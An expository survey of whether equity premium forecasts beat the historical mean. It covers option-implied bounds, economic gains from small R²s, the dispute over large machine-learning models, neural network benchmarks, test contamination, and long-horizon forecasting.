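Option prices can be used to forecast returns without regressing past returns on predictors. In 2017, Ian Martin derived a lower bound on the equity premium from S&P 500 option prices and argued that the bound is close enough to the premium to serve as a forecast.

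The derivation uses a stochastic discount factor, m, which is the value investors place today on a dollar in each possible future, relative to the probability of that future. It is high in bad times, when an extra dollar is worth more. The price of any payoff X is the expected value of m·X. Let D be today's price of a certain dollar at the end of the period, and let R be the index at the end of the period divided by its forward price, the price agreed today for delivery then. The argument is:

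1. Option prices imply a set of "risk-neutral" probabilities, which weight each outcome by m as well as by its true probability. Under these probabilities, R has a mean of 1 and a variance of E[mR²]/D − 1.
2. The covariance between mR and R under the true probabilities is E[mR²] − D·E[R], because the forward price makes E[mR] equal to D.
3. Combining these gives E[R] − 1 = risk-neutral variance − cov(mR, R)/D.
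4. If the covariance is zero or negative, the expected return above the forward price is at least as large as the risk-neutral variance.

Dividing by D turns this into a bound on the equity premium and changes the value little at short horizons. The assumption in the fourth step is plausible for risk-averse investors. If m is proportional to R to the power −γ, where γ measures risk aversion, mR falls as R rises whenever γ is above one. When γ equals one, the covariance is zero and the bound is exact.

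The forecaster computes the risk-neutral variance by adding up the prices of puts with strikes below the forward price and calls with strikes above it. If options imply an annual volatility of 20%, the variance is 0.04 and the forecast premium is about 4% a year. At a volatility of 40%, as in a panic, the premium is about 16%. In 2020, Fousseni Chabi-Yo and Johnathan Loudis proposed another bound that also uses the skewness and tail thickness of the risk-neutral distribution.

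Shiraya, Yamakami and Yamazaki (2026), in *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices*, go further and estimate m itself. They describe its logarithm as a polynomial in the market return divided by current volatility, fit this to past option prices and payoffs, and combine it with today's option prices to get an expected return. They compared the forecasts with both bounds and with the historical average, using forecasts from December 2009 and outcomes to February 2023. Their reported comparisons imply these R²s against the historical average:

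| Horizon | Martin's bound | Chabi-Yo and Loudis's bound | Estimated m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 90 days | 3.3% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 180 days | 1.9% | 10.3% | 11.1% |
| 360 days | −3.9% | 12.5% | 22.6% |

These are some of the highest scores for the US market, but the test favours the option-based forecasts in several ways. The historical average starts only in 1996. After 14 years of data, its standard error is nearly five percentage points a year, about the size of the premium, so it is a much weaker benchmark than one that begins in 1871. At the 360-day horizon, the test contains only about 13 separate years.

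Shiraya and colleagues also chose a fourth-degree polynomial because it performed best and most consistently in the same test period. At 360 days, the fifth- and sixth-degree versions scored 10.4% and 11.4%, while the third-degree version scored below −500%. The 22.6% therefore partly reflects hindsight. The two bounds are better evidence in this respect because they have no coefficients to fit.

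Martin's bound still did badly from December 2013 to December 2017, when its implied R² at 90 days was about −18%. Markets were calm, so the bound was low, but stocks kept rising. A lower bound can be correct and still forecast poorly if the true premium is well above it.

### What a small R² is worth

An R² below 1% sounds worthless, but it can make a noticeable difference to an investor. Campbell and Thompson consider someone who divides money between stocks and Treasury bills for one period and wants to maximize

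expected return − (γ/2) × variance of return

where γ is the investor's risk aversion. The best share to hold in stocks is the forecast premium divided by γ times the variance of the forecast error.

An investor with no predictor always forecasts the average premium μ. If returns have variance σ², the investor puts a share μ/(γσ²) of the portfolio in stocks and earns an average excess return of μ²/(γσ²). This equals S²/γ, where S is the market's Sharpe ratio.

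An investor with a predictor holds more when the forecast is high and less when it is low. Let the forecast be μ + x, where x averages zero and accounts for a share R² of the variance of returns. The variance of the forecast error is then σ²(1 − R²), and the average excess return is the average of (μ + x)² divided by γσ²(1 − R²), which simplifies to

(S² + R²) ÷ [γ(1 − R²)]

When R² and S² are small, this exceeds S²/γ by about R²/γ, a proportional gain of

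R²/S²

The R² should therefore be judged against the squared Sharpe ratio (S²), not 100%. For US stocks since 1871, the monthly S² is about 1.2%. The smoothed earnings-price ratio, with both constraints, has a monthly R² of 0.43%, so the investor's average excess return rises by 0.43/1.2, or 36%. For an investor with a risk aversion (γ) of three, the gain is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

The gain requires large trades. If the premium averages 0.54% a month and returns have a standard deviation of 5%, this investor would hold 72% in stocks without the predictor. The predictor typically moves the monthly forecast between 0.21% and 0.87%, which moves the share in stocks between 28% and 116%.

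Some of the extra return compensates for extra risk. In this model, the portfolio's variance and average excess return both rise by 36%. Adjusted for risk, the benefit is about half as large, or 0.9 points a year. If risk were held constant, the predictor would raise the average excess return by about 17%.

The same formula explains why Campbell and Thompson distrust very high R²s. They put the squared Sharpe ratio of annual returns at 11.8%. An investor who could rely on the 22.6% R² from option prices at 360 days would earn nearly four times the usual average excess return. Larger R²s are more believable at longer horizons, because the squared Sharpe ratio grows with the horizon, but 22.6% is large even for a year.

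### Certainty-equivalent gains and their limits

Researchers measure the benefit in actual data with the certainty equivalent, the risk-free return that an investor would accept in place of a risky strategy. For the investor above, it is the strategy's average return minus γ/2 times the variance of its returns. The certainty-equivalent gain is the certainty equivalent of a strategy that uses the model's forecasts minus that of a strategy that uses the historical mean. It can be read as the highest annual fee the investor would pay for the model.

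Campbell and Thompson computed these gains for a γ of three. They kept the share in stocks between 0% and 150%, so the investor could neither bet on a fall nor borrow more than half of the portfolio's value. The table shows monthly forecasts from the smoothed earnings-price ratio, with gains in percentage points a year:

| Period | R², estimated | R², theoretical | Gain, estimated | Gain, theoretical |
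|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927–1956 | 0.56% | 1.33% | 0.53 | 1.89 |
| 1956–1980 | 0.80% | 0.51% | 0.75 | −0.04 |
| 1980–2005 | −1.06% | 0.01% | −2.73 | 0.46 |

A forecast's accuracy does not always determine whether it helps the investor. Forecasts with theoretical coefficients were more accurate than the mean from 1956 to 1980 but did not benefit the investor. From 1980 to 2005 they helped the investor, even though they were barely as accurate as the mean. One reason is the borrowing limit, which prevents an investor who already holds 150% in stocks from buying more when the forecast rises, however accurate it is.

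The limit often matters because stocks have returned much more than Treasury bills. In Welch and Goyal's version of the test, the strategy that used the term spread was at the 150% limit in 59.3% of months. That strategy and the one that used equity issuing each had a certainty-equivalent gain of 0.14 percentage points a month. Forecasts from the dividend-price ratio had a lower squared error than the mean, but using them reduced the investor's certainty-equivalent return by 0.10 points a month.

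Some of these gains come from holding more stocks rather than from good timing. Welch and Goyal found that even a predictor with a higher RMSE than the historical mean could produce a gain. To check whether holding more stocks explained this, they raised risk aversion (γ) to 7.48, where an investor would have been indifferent between stocks and Treasury bills. About half of the term spread's gain disappeared, and the gain from equity issuing fell from 0.137 to 0.087 points a month.

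Trading costs reduce the gains further. Welch and Goyal cite an estimate that buying and selling large stocks cost institutions about 0.38% per round trip in the early 1990s, and more in earlier periods. The strategy based on net equity expansion gained only 0.015 points a month and required the investor to trade an extra 4.6% of the portfolio. At that rate, the extra trading would cost 0.017 points, more than the gain. The larger gains could exceed such costs. Campbell and Thompson left trading costs out of their calculations, but they argue that gains of half a point a year, which are common in their results, are large enough to cover substantial costs.

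Delays in the data can matter more than costs. The constrained regression on consumption, wealth and income gained 0.06 points a month if investors had the figures at once. But the government publishes them one to two months later, and a one-month delay turned the gain into a loss of 0.12 points.

The comparison strategy matters too. *Equity Premium Forecasts Tend to Perform Worse Against a Buy-and-Hold Benchmark* (Löffler, 2021) shows that holding stocks can be much harder to beat than trading on the historical mean. This depends on the sample, since in Welch and Goyal's data, holding the market had a certainty equivalent of 0.79% a month, slightly below the 0.82% from trading on the historical mean.

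Löffler also points out that researchers seldom test whether economic gains are statistically significant. These gains are very noisy. If two strategies typically differ by 40 percentage points in their share of stocks, and stocks have a monthly standard deviation of 5%, the difference between the strategies' returns has a standard deviation of about 2% a month. Even over 50 years, the average monthly difference has a standard error of 0.08 percentage points. A gain of 0.14 points a month, among the best in Welch and Goyal's test, would be less than two standard errors from zero.

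## Do machine-learning models beat the historical mean?

In monthly forecasts of the US stock market, large machine-learning models have not reliably been more accurate than the historical mean. The best-known claim in their favour is about trading profits rather than accuracy. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more coefficients than observations do better. Their largest model estimates 12,000 coefficients from as little as 12 months of returns. By the usual reasoning about estimation error, even 15 coefficients need decades of data, so such a model should be useless.

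### How the large models work

Kelly and colleagues use 15 predictors: 14 of Welch and Goyal's variables and last month's market return. They assume that returns depend on these through some smooth function whose shape nobody knows, and approximate it with random Fourier features, which are wave-shaped functions of the predictors:

1. Draw 15 random numbers from a standard normal distribution and use them as weights to add up the 15 predictors.
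2. Multiply the sum by 2, then take its sine and its cosine. This gives two features.
3. Repeat with new random weights until there are 12,000 features.
4. Regress the returns of the last 12 months on the features, and forecast the next month.
5. Hold stocks in proportion to the forecast.

With 12 returns and 12,000 coefficients, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Ridge regression chooses among them by adding a penalty on large coefficients. It minimizes

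average squared error in the window + z × sum of squared coefficients

A larger z pulls the coefficients closer to zero. The limit as z approaches zero is called ridgeless regression, which gives the exact fit with the smallest coefficients.

A model that fits its training data exactly usually forecasts badly, and its error is largest when the number of features is close to the number of observations. With many more features than observations, each coefficient can be small, so the forecasts become less erratic and the error falls again. Statisticians call this pattern double descent, and they use the term benign overfitting when such a model still forecasts well.

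In the working-paper version of their study, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) prove that, under their assumptions, expected accuracy and trading performance keep rising with the number of features, because a larger model comes closer to the unknown function. They report that on US data from 1926 to 2020, their strategy improved the annual Sharpe ratio by roughly 0.47 over holding the market, with a t-statistic near 3. The strategy reduced its stock holdings before 14 of 15 recessions.

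The 0.47 looks more like the strategy's own Sharpe ratio than an improvement on the market's. When *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* reruns the method for 1931 to 2020, the strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.46, against 0.51 for the market. The strategy's alpha is still significant, with a t-statistic of 3.02. Combining the strategy with the market in the best proportions, which are known only in hindsight, would have given a Sharpe ratio of about 0.60.

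### Good profits from bad forecasts

Kelly and colleagues report these profits even though most of their models have a strongly negative out-of-sample R². The two results are compatible because the Sharpe ratio ignores the scale of the forecasts. Let g be the best possible forecast, and suppose that it would have an R² of q against a forecast of zero. If a model always forecasts k times g, its R² is

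q × (2k − k²)

When q is 1%, the R² is 1% for k = 1, zero for k = 2, and −15% for k = 5. The strategy's annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.35 in all three cases, because multiplying every position by k multiplies the average gain and the risk by the same factor.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that R² is a poor measure of economic value. That holds for an investor who uses the forecast only as a signal and sizes positions separately. Campbell and Thompson's investor takes each forecast at face value and gains in proportion to the same 2k − k², so a negative R² means a loss for that investor.

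The relevant evidence of forecasting skill is a strategy's alpha. A positive Sharpe ratio doesn't show skill, because someone who forecasts the same positive return every month always holds stocks and earns the market's Sharpe ratio. Much of the debate is about whether a simpler rule would have earned the same alpha.

### A weighted average of twelve returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows what the ridgeless forecast amounts to when the features vastly outnumber the months. It is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the window, although the weights need not add up to one. Each weight depends on how closely the predictors in that month resembled today's predictors. With very many features, and before a further rescaling step, the similarity of two months is approximately

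exp(−2 × squared distance between their predictors)

Two months have a similarity of 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at a distance of 1, and 0.0003 at a distance of 2.

Most of the predictors move slowly, so the past month most similar to the current one is usually the latest. The forecast therefore puts most weight on recent returns, and the strategy follows momentum, buying after the market has risen. When the predictors are volatile, all past months look different from the current one, so the weights shrink and the strategy holds less stock. Nagel calls this volatility-timed momentum. It would explain why the strategy cuts its stock holdings before recessions even if it cannot predict them, because the predictors tend to become more volatile then.

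An ordinary regression forecast is also a weighted sum of past returns, but it gives negative weight to months in which the predictor was far on the other side of its average from today's value. It estimates the slope from this contrast between high and low values, and twelve months of a slow-moving variable contain very little contrast. With a window of several decades, the large model could average the returns that followed much earlier months resembling the current one, as it is designed to do.

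Nagel tested this explanation in three ways. A simple rule, which gives linearly declining weights to the last 12 returns and divides by the volatility of the predictors, performed about as well as the large model and accounted for most of its alpha. He then added an artificial component to the returns so that losses tended to follow gains. The large model still followed a momentum strategy and had a negative alpha. Finally, he scrambled the predictors to remove most of their information about returns while keeping their persistence and volatility, and the alpha hardly changed.

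### The replies

Bryan Kelly and Semyon Malamud answered their critics in 2025. According to *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, they object that Nagel's momentum rule is an unfair benchmark because he derived it from their results. This is a reasonable objection to comparing the two strategies' profits, but it does not affect the tests with artificial returns and scrambled predictors, which don't require a rival strategy.

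A second dispute concerns the random weights. Jonathan Berk pointed out that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 sets of random features, so they don't describe a strategy that anyone could have followed. Daniel Buncic averaged the forecasts across the sets before computing the Sharpe ratio and found that performance no longer rose with model size. According to Nagel, Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging many small models in effect creates a large one. This is algebraically correct, since an average of linear models is linear in all their features. But it also means that a forecaster can get the benefit by averaging small models, without fitting any model that has more coefficients than observations.

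Other critics argue that the data cannot support the claim. Álvaro Cartea and co-authors show that errors in measuring the predictors limit the benefit of using larger models, and Hasan Fallahgoul derives bounds that imply samples this short are too small to learn complex relationships. In a passage that Capponi and colleagues quote, Kelly and Malamud themselves acknowledge that financial relationships probably change over time and that more work is needed to make large models robust to such changes.

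### When the best ridge forecast is the historical mean

*(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, by Hui Guo, Jiawei Huang, Runze Li and Yan Yu, goes further and argues that the large models add nothing to an average of recent returns. Its starting point is that the number of coefficients is a bad measure of complexity when a penalty holds them down. A better one is the effective degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly the fitted values respond to the data. For ridge regression with an unpenalized intercept, they are

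1 + sum of d/(d + z)

where the d's are the variances of the features along their separate directions of movement, known as eigenvalues. A direction with a variance far above z counts almost fully, and one far below z hardly counts.

With 12 months of data, at most 11 of these variances are above zero once each feature is measured from its average. The model therefore cannot have more than 12 effective degrees of freedom, even with 12,000 features. The features are scaled to a variance of one, so the 11 variances total about 12,000 and average about 1,100. At a penalty of 1,000, the setting with the highest Sharpe ratio in Kelly and colleagues' work, the model has at most 6.7 effective degrees of freedom. At a penalty of 10⁹, it has 1.00001, which leaves only the intercept, so the forecast is the average return in the window.

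The paper proves that this is the best possible outcome if the features have no predictive power. In the simplest case, with unrelated features of equal variance, the best penalty is

z = (P/T) × noise variance ÷ signal

where P is the number of features, T the number of months, and the signal is the sum of the squared true slopes. As the signal goes to zero, the best penalty goes to infinity and the forecast becomes the mean.

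By the same formula, a real but weak signal makes little difference with so short a window. If the true R² is 0.5%, the noise is 199 times the signal, and with 1,000 features per month the best penalty is about 199,000. That leaves 1.06 effective degrees of freedom.

The theorem also shows why falling errors are not evidence of a signal. For ridgeless regression on unrelated, useless features, estimating the slopes raises the squared error by

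noise variance ÷ (P/T − 1)

The increase equals the noise variance when there are twice as many features as months, and 0.1% of that variance when there are 1,000 times as many. The larger model is more accurate only because its forecasts vary less.

The theorem requires independent errors with the same distribution, and features that are linear mixtures of independent variables with a mean of zero. No single direction of variation in the features may dominate, and the variances along these directions may not be too close to zero on average. The numbers of features and months must both grow without limit, at a fixed ratio other than one. The paper concedes that real returns and predictors do not behave this way and that the windows are short. Its 12,000 features are also functions of only 15 variables, so they are far from being mixtures of independent ones. More importantly, the theorem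 assumes that the slopes are zero, which has to be tested with data.

### What the data show with a 12-month window

The study therefore reruns the strategy with and without an intercept. It also tests a strategy that holds stocks in proportion to the average return over the last 12 months. The table covers 1931 to 2020, and its last column gives the t-statistic of the alpha after controlling for the market and this rolling-mean strategy.

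| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t of alpha, market only | t of alpha, market and mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling mean | 0.43 | 2.70 | – |
| Intercept, z = 10⁹ | 0.43 | 2.70 | 0.91 |
| Intercept, z = 1,000 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| Intercept, ridgeless | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| No intercept, z = 1,000 | 0.46 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| No intercept, ridgeless | 0.40 | 2.96 | 1.88 |
| No intercept, centred features, z = 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
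| No intercept, centred features, ridgeless | 0.18 | 1.67 | 1.45 |

With an intercept and a penalty of 10⁹, the strategy's returns have a correlation of 1.00 with those of the rolling-mean strategy. Even the ridgeless version has a correlation of 0.86, and its out-of-sample R² against the rolling mean is −1%. When the penalty is selected each month using past data, it is set to the maximum of 10⁹ in 48% of months.

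Kelly and colleagues left out the intercept and did not centre the features by subtracting each one's average. Kelly and Malamud defend this by arguing that the average monthly return, 0.7%, is close to zero. But 0.7% a month is more than 8% a year, which is the entire equity premium in their sample. A feature that hardly moves within a year can act as the missing intercept. If the feature stays near 0.8, a coefficient of 0.01 adds about 0.8% to every forecast. Centring the features removes this substitute and most of the performance.

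The original version, however, differs somewhat from the rolling-mean strategy. Its returns have a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.5 with that strategy's returns, and its alpha after controlling for them is still significant at the 10% level.

Another test replaced the predictors with randomly chosen stretches of data from other dates, which cannot contain information about the returns they are matched with. The average t-statistic of the alpha over the market was 2.88 across 100 such trials, compared with 2.82 for the real predictors.

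The rolling mean is a weak forecast. If monthly returns are uncorrelated, a 12-month average has a squared error about 8% higher than a long-run average. A model that ties with the rolling mean would therefore have an R² of about −8% against Campbell and Thompson's benchmark. As a trading signal, the rolling mean did well before 1975, with a t-statistic of 3.00, which suggests some momentum in the market in those years. From 1975 to 2020, neither the rolling mean nor any of the large models had a significant alpha with the 12-month window.

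### Longer windows

The evidence is more favourable to the large models when they have more data. With a 120-month window and an intercept, the ridgeless strategy's alpha has a t-statistic of 2.25 after controlling for the market and the rolling mean. The study discounts this result because it is not significant in either half of the sample, investors could not have known which penalty would work, and it is the best of many combinations. Choosing the penalty from past data lowers the t-statistic to 1.89.

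The study's own trials with randomly chosen features are more favorable to the model. For the 120-month window, the real features produced a higher R² and a higher t-statistic over the market than all 100 random replacements. That would happen by chance about 1% of the time for a single window and about 3% of the time for the best of three. The R² still rounds to zero, so any gain in accuracy is tiny.

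*Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2026) tests how stable the profits are by repeating Kelly and colleagues' procedure over 15-year periods. The average monthly return was about 7% from 2005 to 2019, 0.5% from 1975 to 1989 and 4% over the full sample. These returns depend on position size and include the reward for simply holding stocks, but the differences between periods are large. Increasing the multiplier in the second step, which Kelly and colleagues set to 2, made the results steadier and pushed the average return towards zero. Nagel's formula predicts this, because a larger multiplier makes every past month look less similar to the present.

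Laguerre asks when ridge regression on random features can beat a forecast of zero. With a large enough penalty, it always can if the signal is concentrated in the main directions in which the features move, but if the signal is spread evenly over all directions, it never can, whatever the penalty. For US market returns from 1930 to 2020, he estimates that the signal is 0.68% of the noise and moderately concentrated, so some gain should be possible, but only if the penalty is not close to zero. This contradicts the case for ridgeless regression. He finds that guarding against a loss of 99.99% of the signal after estimation raises the minimum penalty about 100-fold.

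He then traded on such forecasts from 1990 to 2020, using ten-year windows. For an investor with a risk aversion of two who neither borrowed nor sold short, the strategy had a certainty equivalent of 7.95% a year, against 2.63% for the zero forecast. The difference is highly significant, but an investor using the zero forecast holds only Treasury bills, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model did better than the historical mean.

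### Single stocks and industries

Machine learning has a better record in ranking stocks against one another. In Gu, Kelly and Xiu's 2020 tests on individual US stocks, trees and neural networks did best, mainly because they capture interactions between company characteristics that a linear regression misses. The models also have far more data, since each month supplies thousands of returns instead of one, but the advantage is smaller than that number suggests because the returns of different stocks partly move together. Nagel also accepts that a short window may hold useful information when a model can compare similar companies as well as similar months. Capponi and colleagues' industry forecasts also had a positive score, though their study and Gu, Kelly and Xiu's both used the zero benchmark.

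### Neural networks and price levels

Many studies train neural networks to forecast the level of a stock index rather than its return, and report very small errors. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) compared such models with a no-change forecast, which predicts that the S&P 500 will close tomorrow where it closed today. It used daily data from January 2006 to July 2025 and tested the models on the last 966 trading days. The inputs included the index, its expected volatility, interest rates, unemployment and technical indicators.

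A recurrent neural network processes the last five days in order, carrying a summary of the earlier days forward at each step. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network is a recurrent network with extra components that control how much of the summary to keep. Sitaula and Opitz trained each of 24 network designs 30 times. For two of the best designs, they also averaged the forecasts of ten networks into an ensemble. The last column shows the R² against the no-change forecast, calculated from the errors.

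| Forecast | RMSE, index points | Implied R² |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 | 0% |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | −5.6% |
| Best LSTM, average of 30 runs | 54.06 | −3.4% |
| Best recurrent network, average of 30 runs | 53.97 | −3.1% |
| LSTM ensemble | 53.90 | −2.8% |
| Recurrent ensemble | 53.71 | −2.1% |

No design had an average RMSE below that of the no-change forecast. Sitaula and Opitz selected the ensembles' designs by their errors in the test period, which gave the ensembles some benefit of hindsight. Even so, neither ensemble's accuracy differed significantly from the benchmark's in Diebold-Mariano tests (p = 0.18 and 0.25). This doesn't rule out a little skill. The recurrent ensemble's result implies a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points for its R², so a true R² of 0.5% would be compatible with the data.

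For daily data, the no-change forecast is practically the same as the historical mean. The index rose by about two points a day over the test period, and knowing this in advance would have lowered the RMSE by only 0.04 points.

An RMSE of 53 points sounds impressive for an index that was mostly between 4,000 and 6,000, but it contains no information about skill. Tomorrow's price is today's price plus today's price times the return, so

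error in the price = today's price × error in the return

The 53 points are therefore about 1% of the index, the size of an ordinary daily move. The no-change forecast does not predict returns, yet its correlation with actual prices is 0.997. On a chart, the two lines are one day apart and almost indistinguishable. A model that predicted daily returns with an R² of 0.5% would be valuable, but it would lower the RMSE only from 53.16 to 53.03.

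Sitaula and Opitz describe three practices that make published results look better. Some researchers smooth the test-period prices before scoring the forecasts, which can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 points because the model no longer has to predict the noise. Some report only the best of many training runs, which can lower it by another one to three points. Many leave out the no-change forecast, so readers cannot tell that the model is no better. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that together these practices can reduce the reported RMSE from about 55 to 34. One of their own 180 runs of single-layer recurrent networks had an RMSE of 52.99, so even a study that used unsmoothed prices could have reported a success by picking that run.

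### Pretrained models and contaminated tests

A newer approach uses models already trained on very large datasets. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* tests models pretrained on time series from many fields. Used off the shelf, they forecast daily stock returns poorly, but models of the same type trained from scratch on financial data did considerably better. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* uses language models to assess newspaper reports and finds that ChatGPT's assessments predict the US market better than DeepSeek's.

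Such tests are out of sample only if the model's training data end before the test period begins. Suppose a researcher uses a language model trained on text up to 2024 to classify a news report from February 2020 as good or bad for stocks. The training data include thousands of accounts of the crash that followed. Even if the researcher supplies only information from February 2020, the model's coefficients contain later information, as Lettau and Ludvigson's full-sample coefficients did. A pretrained time-series model has the same problem if its training data include test-period stock prices or other test-period series that moved with them.

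Very little leakage is enough to spoil a test. If a model had memorized the exact return in one month out of 200, picked at random, and forecast the mean in all the others, its expected R² would be 0.5%. Crashes are a bigger risk, because people write about them most and because they dominate the squared errors. With a monthly standard deviation of 5%, a model that had memorized a single 20% fall would have an R² of nearly 3% over 50 years.

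Hiding names and dates makes it harder for a model to recall what happened, but it can still recognize a distinctive event. Researchers can also train a separate model for each date on older data only, but this takes a lot of computing, and the early models have much less training data. The cleanest test uses only returns from after the training data end, which leaves very few months for a recent model. With 24 monthly forecasts and a true R² of 0.5%, the standard error of the measured R² is about three percentage points. Daily returns or a large number of stocks provide more evidence in the same time, but they don't directly test whether the model can forecast next month's market return.

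## Do forecasts several years ahead beat the historical mean?

Some forecasts of ten- or twenty-year returns have scored far higher against the historical mean than monthly forecasts do, with out-of-sample R²s of 30% or more. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a century of data contains only ten separate decades. At five years, most predictors economists have tried did worse than the mean.

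### Two ways to forecast several periods ahead

A forecaster who wants the return over the next h periods can forecast it directly or build it up from one-period forecasts. The direct method regresses past h-period returns on the predictor:

r(t+1) + … + r(t+h) = A + B·x(t) + error

The iterated method keeps the one-period regression, with its slope b, and adds a model of the predictor itself:

x(t+1) = c + φ·x(t) + v(t+1)

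The persistence φ is the share of today's gap between x and its average m that is expected to remain next period. The forecaster uses this equation to forecast x for each coming period, turns each value into a one-period return forecast, and adds these up. If μ is the average return per period, the result is

h·μ + b·(x(t) − m)·(1 − φ^h)/(1 − φ)

With a monthly φ of 0.98 and a horizon of 60 months, the last factor is 35. If the predictor currently raises next month's forecast by 0.1 percentage points, it raises the five-year forecast by 3.5 points. The increase would be 6 points if x never returned to its average.

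The iterated method makes better use of the data because it estimates b and φ from every period. But it relies on the equation for x being right at every step. Suppose a valuation ratio is the sum of a slow-moving part and some short-lived noise. The noise lowers the correlation between one month and the next, so the estimated φ is too low and the iterated forecast returns to the average too soon. A direct regression doesn't require a model of how x moves, but its slope estimate is noisier.

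Even when the equation is right, a small error in φ has a large effect at long horizons. With 20 years of monthly data and a true φ of 0.98, least squares underestimates φ by about 0.016 on average. This bias alone lowers the factor of 35 to about 25. For valuation ratios, Stambaugh's upward bias in b has the opposite effect.

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, compared the two methods on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. Their main models forecast each series from its own past values, using data available at the time, with most forecasts starting in 1979. The table shows the average MSE of the direct forecasts divided by that of the iterated ones, so a number above one favours iteration:

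| Series and number of past values used | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All series, four | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All series, twelve | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Prices, wages and money, four | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, twelve | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Direct forecasts did clearly better than iterated ones only for prices, wages and money, and only when the model used four past values. These series depend on more than four past values, so the model was wrong and iteration compounded its errors. Using twelve past values removed the direct method's advantage. For most series, the direct method's extra noise at 24 months outweighed its protection against a wrong model.

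Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, reach a similar conclusion from theory and simulations. Iterated forecasts are more accurate when estimation error is the main problem, as in small samples and at long horizons, and direct forecasts can be more accurate when the model is wrong. Most studies of long-horizon stock return forecasts use the direct method, even though their samples are small.

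### Which outcomes are known at the forecast date

The direct method also makes it easy to use future data by accident. The regression pairs each predictor value with the return that followed. Suppose someone forecasts the return for 2001 to 2010 at the end of 2000. The latest complete pair matches the predictor at the end of 1990 with the return from 1991 to 2000. The predictor's value at the end of 2000 goes into the forecast but cannot be used to estimate the slope, because the return that follows it is not yet known.

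In general, the latest predictor value that can be used for estimation at date t is from t − h. Clark and McCracken apply this cut-off to both expanding and rolling windows. The mistake is to pair each predictor value with the return that followed it and then train on every pair whose predictor value is dated before the forecast. In the example, the predictor value from the end of 1999 is paired with the return from 2000 to 2009, which covers nine of the ten years the researcher is trying to predict.

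The same rule applies to the historical mean. The researcher can average all the ten-year returns completed by the end of 2000, or multiply the average annual return up to then by ten. The two benchmarks differ slightly because an average of overlapping ten-year returns gives less weight to the earliest and latest years.

Respecting the cut-off leaves very little data at the start of a test. Twenty years of annual returns contain only 11 completed ten-year returns, which overlap, and one 20-year return. The iterated method loses only one period to the cut-off, whatever the horizon.

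### Why R² rises with the horizon

A predictor that explains almost none of next month's return can explain a noticeable share of the return over five years. The predictable part of the h-period return is b·(x(t) − m)·(1 − φ^h)/(1 − φ). If returns are nearly uncorrelated from month to month, the variance of the h-period return is about h times the monthly variance. Dividing the variance of the predictable part by this gives

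h-period R² ≈ one-period R² × [(1 − φ^h)/(1 − φ)]² ÷ h

For a monthly R² of 0.5% and a φ of 0.98:

| Horizon | (1 − φ^h)/(1 − φ) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10.8 | 4.8% |
| 60 months | 35.1 | 10.3% |
| 120 months | 45.6 | 8.7% |
| 240 months | 49.6 | 5.1% |

When x is high this month, it will probably be high next month too, so the monthly forecasts are similar and their sum grows almost in proportion to h. The variance of the sum therefore grows almost in proportion to h², while the variance of the noise grows only in proportion to h. At longer horizons, x drifts back to its average and adds little more to the sum, but the noise keeps accumulating. In this example, R² peaks at about 62 months. With a more persistent predictor, it peaks later and at a higher value.

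Every figure in the table follows from the monthly R² and φ, so the 10.3% at five years reflects the same weak relationship as the 0.5% at one month.

Some measures of accuracy, such as how often a forecast has the right sign, can rise with the horizon even without a predictor. *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (2026) reports that its machine-learning forecasts for individual stocks had the right sign 57.0% of the time at 30 days and 97.6% at 365 days. Much of the 97.6% arises because nearly all the one-year returns in its test were positive, as the paper acknowledges. For the US market, a normal distribution with Welch and Goyal's average and volatility gives a positive equity premium in about 61% of single years and 81% of ten-year periods. The historical mean nearly always predicts a gain, so it would have the right sign about that often.

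### Overlapping returns and repeated evidence

Eighty years of data contain 80 annual returns but only 16 separate five-year returns. Researchers usually let the periods overlap, using 1950 to 1954, 1951 to 1955 and so on, which gives 76 observations. Neighbouring observations share four of their five years, so they are far from independent. Starting a new period every month instead of every year gives about 900 observations from the same 80 years.

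Overlap helps less when the predictor changes slowly. If x were unrelated from year to year, each overlapping observation would add a fresh value of x, and the 80 years would be almost as useful as 80 separate observations. But valuation ratios barely change from year to year. For the dividend yield, which has an annual persistence of 0.953, overlap lowers the variance of the five-year slope by only about 7% if returns are unpredictable, so the 80 years are worth about 17 separate five-year periods instead of 16. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2018) also conclude in *Long-Horizon Predictability* that overlapping returns bring only a marginal benefit.

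This small number of periods can cancel the advantage of a higher R². The predictor with a monthly φ of 0.98 is less persistent, so 20 years of its data are equivalent to about six separate five-year periods. By the break-even rule for estimating a slope, a direct five-year regression then needs a true R² of roughly 13% to match the historical mean, but this predictor has 10.3%. A monthly regression on the same data needs 0.41%, and the predictor has 0.5%. The forecaster should therefore expect to beat the mean one month ahead but lose to it five years ahead.

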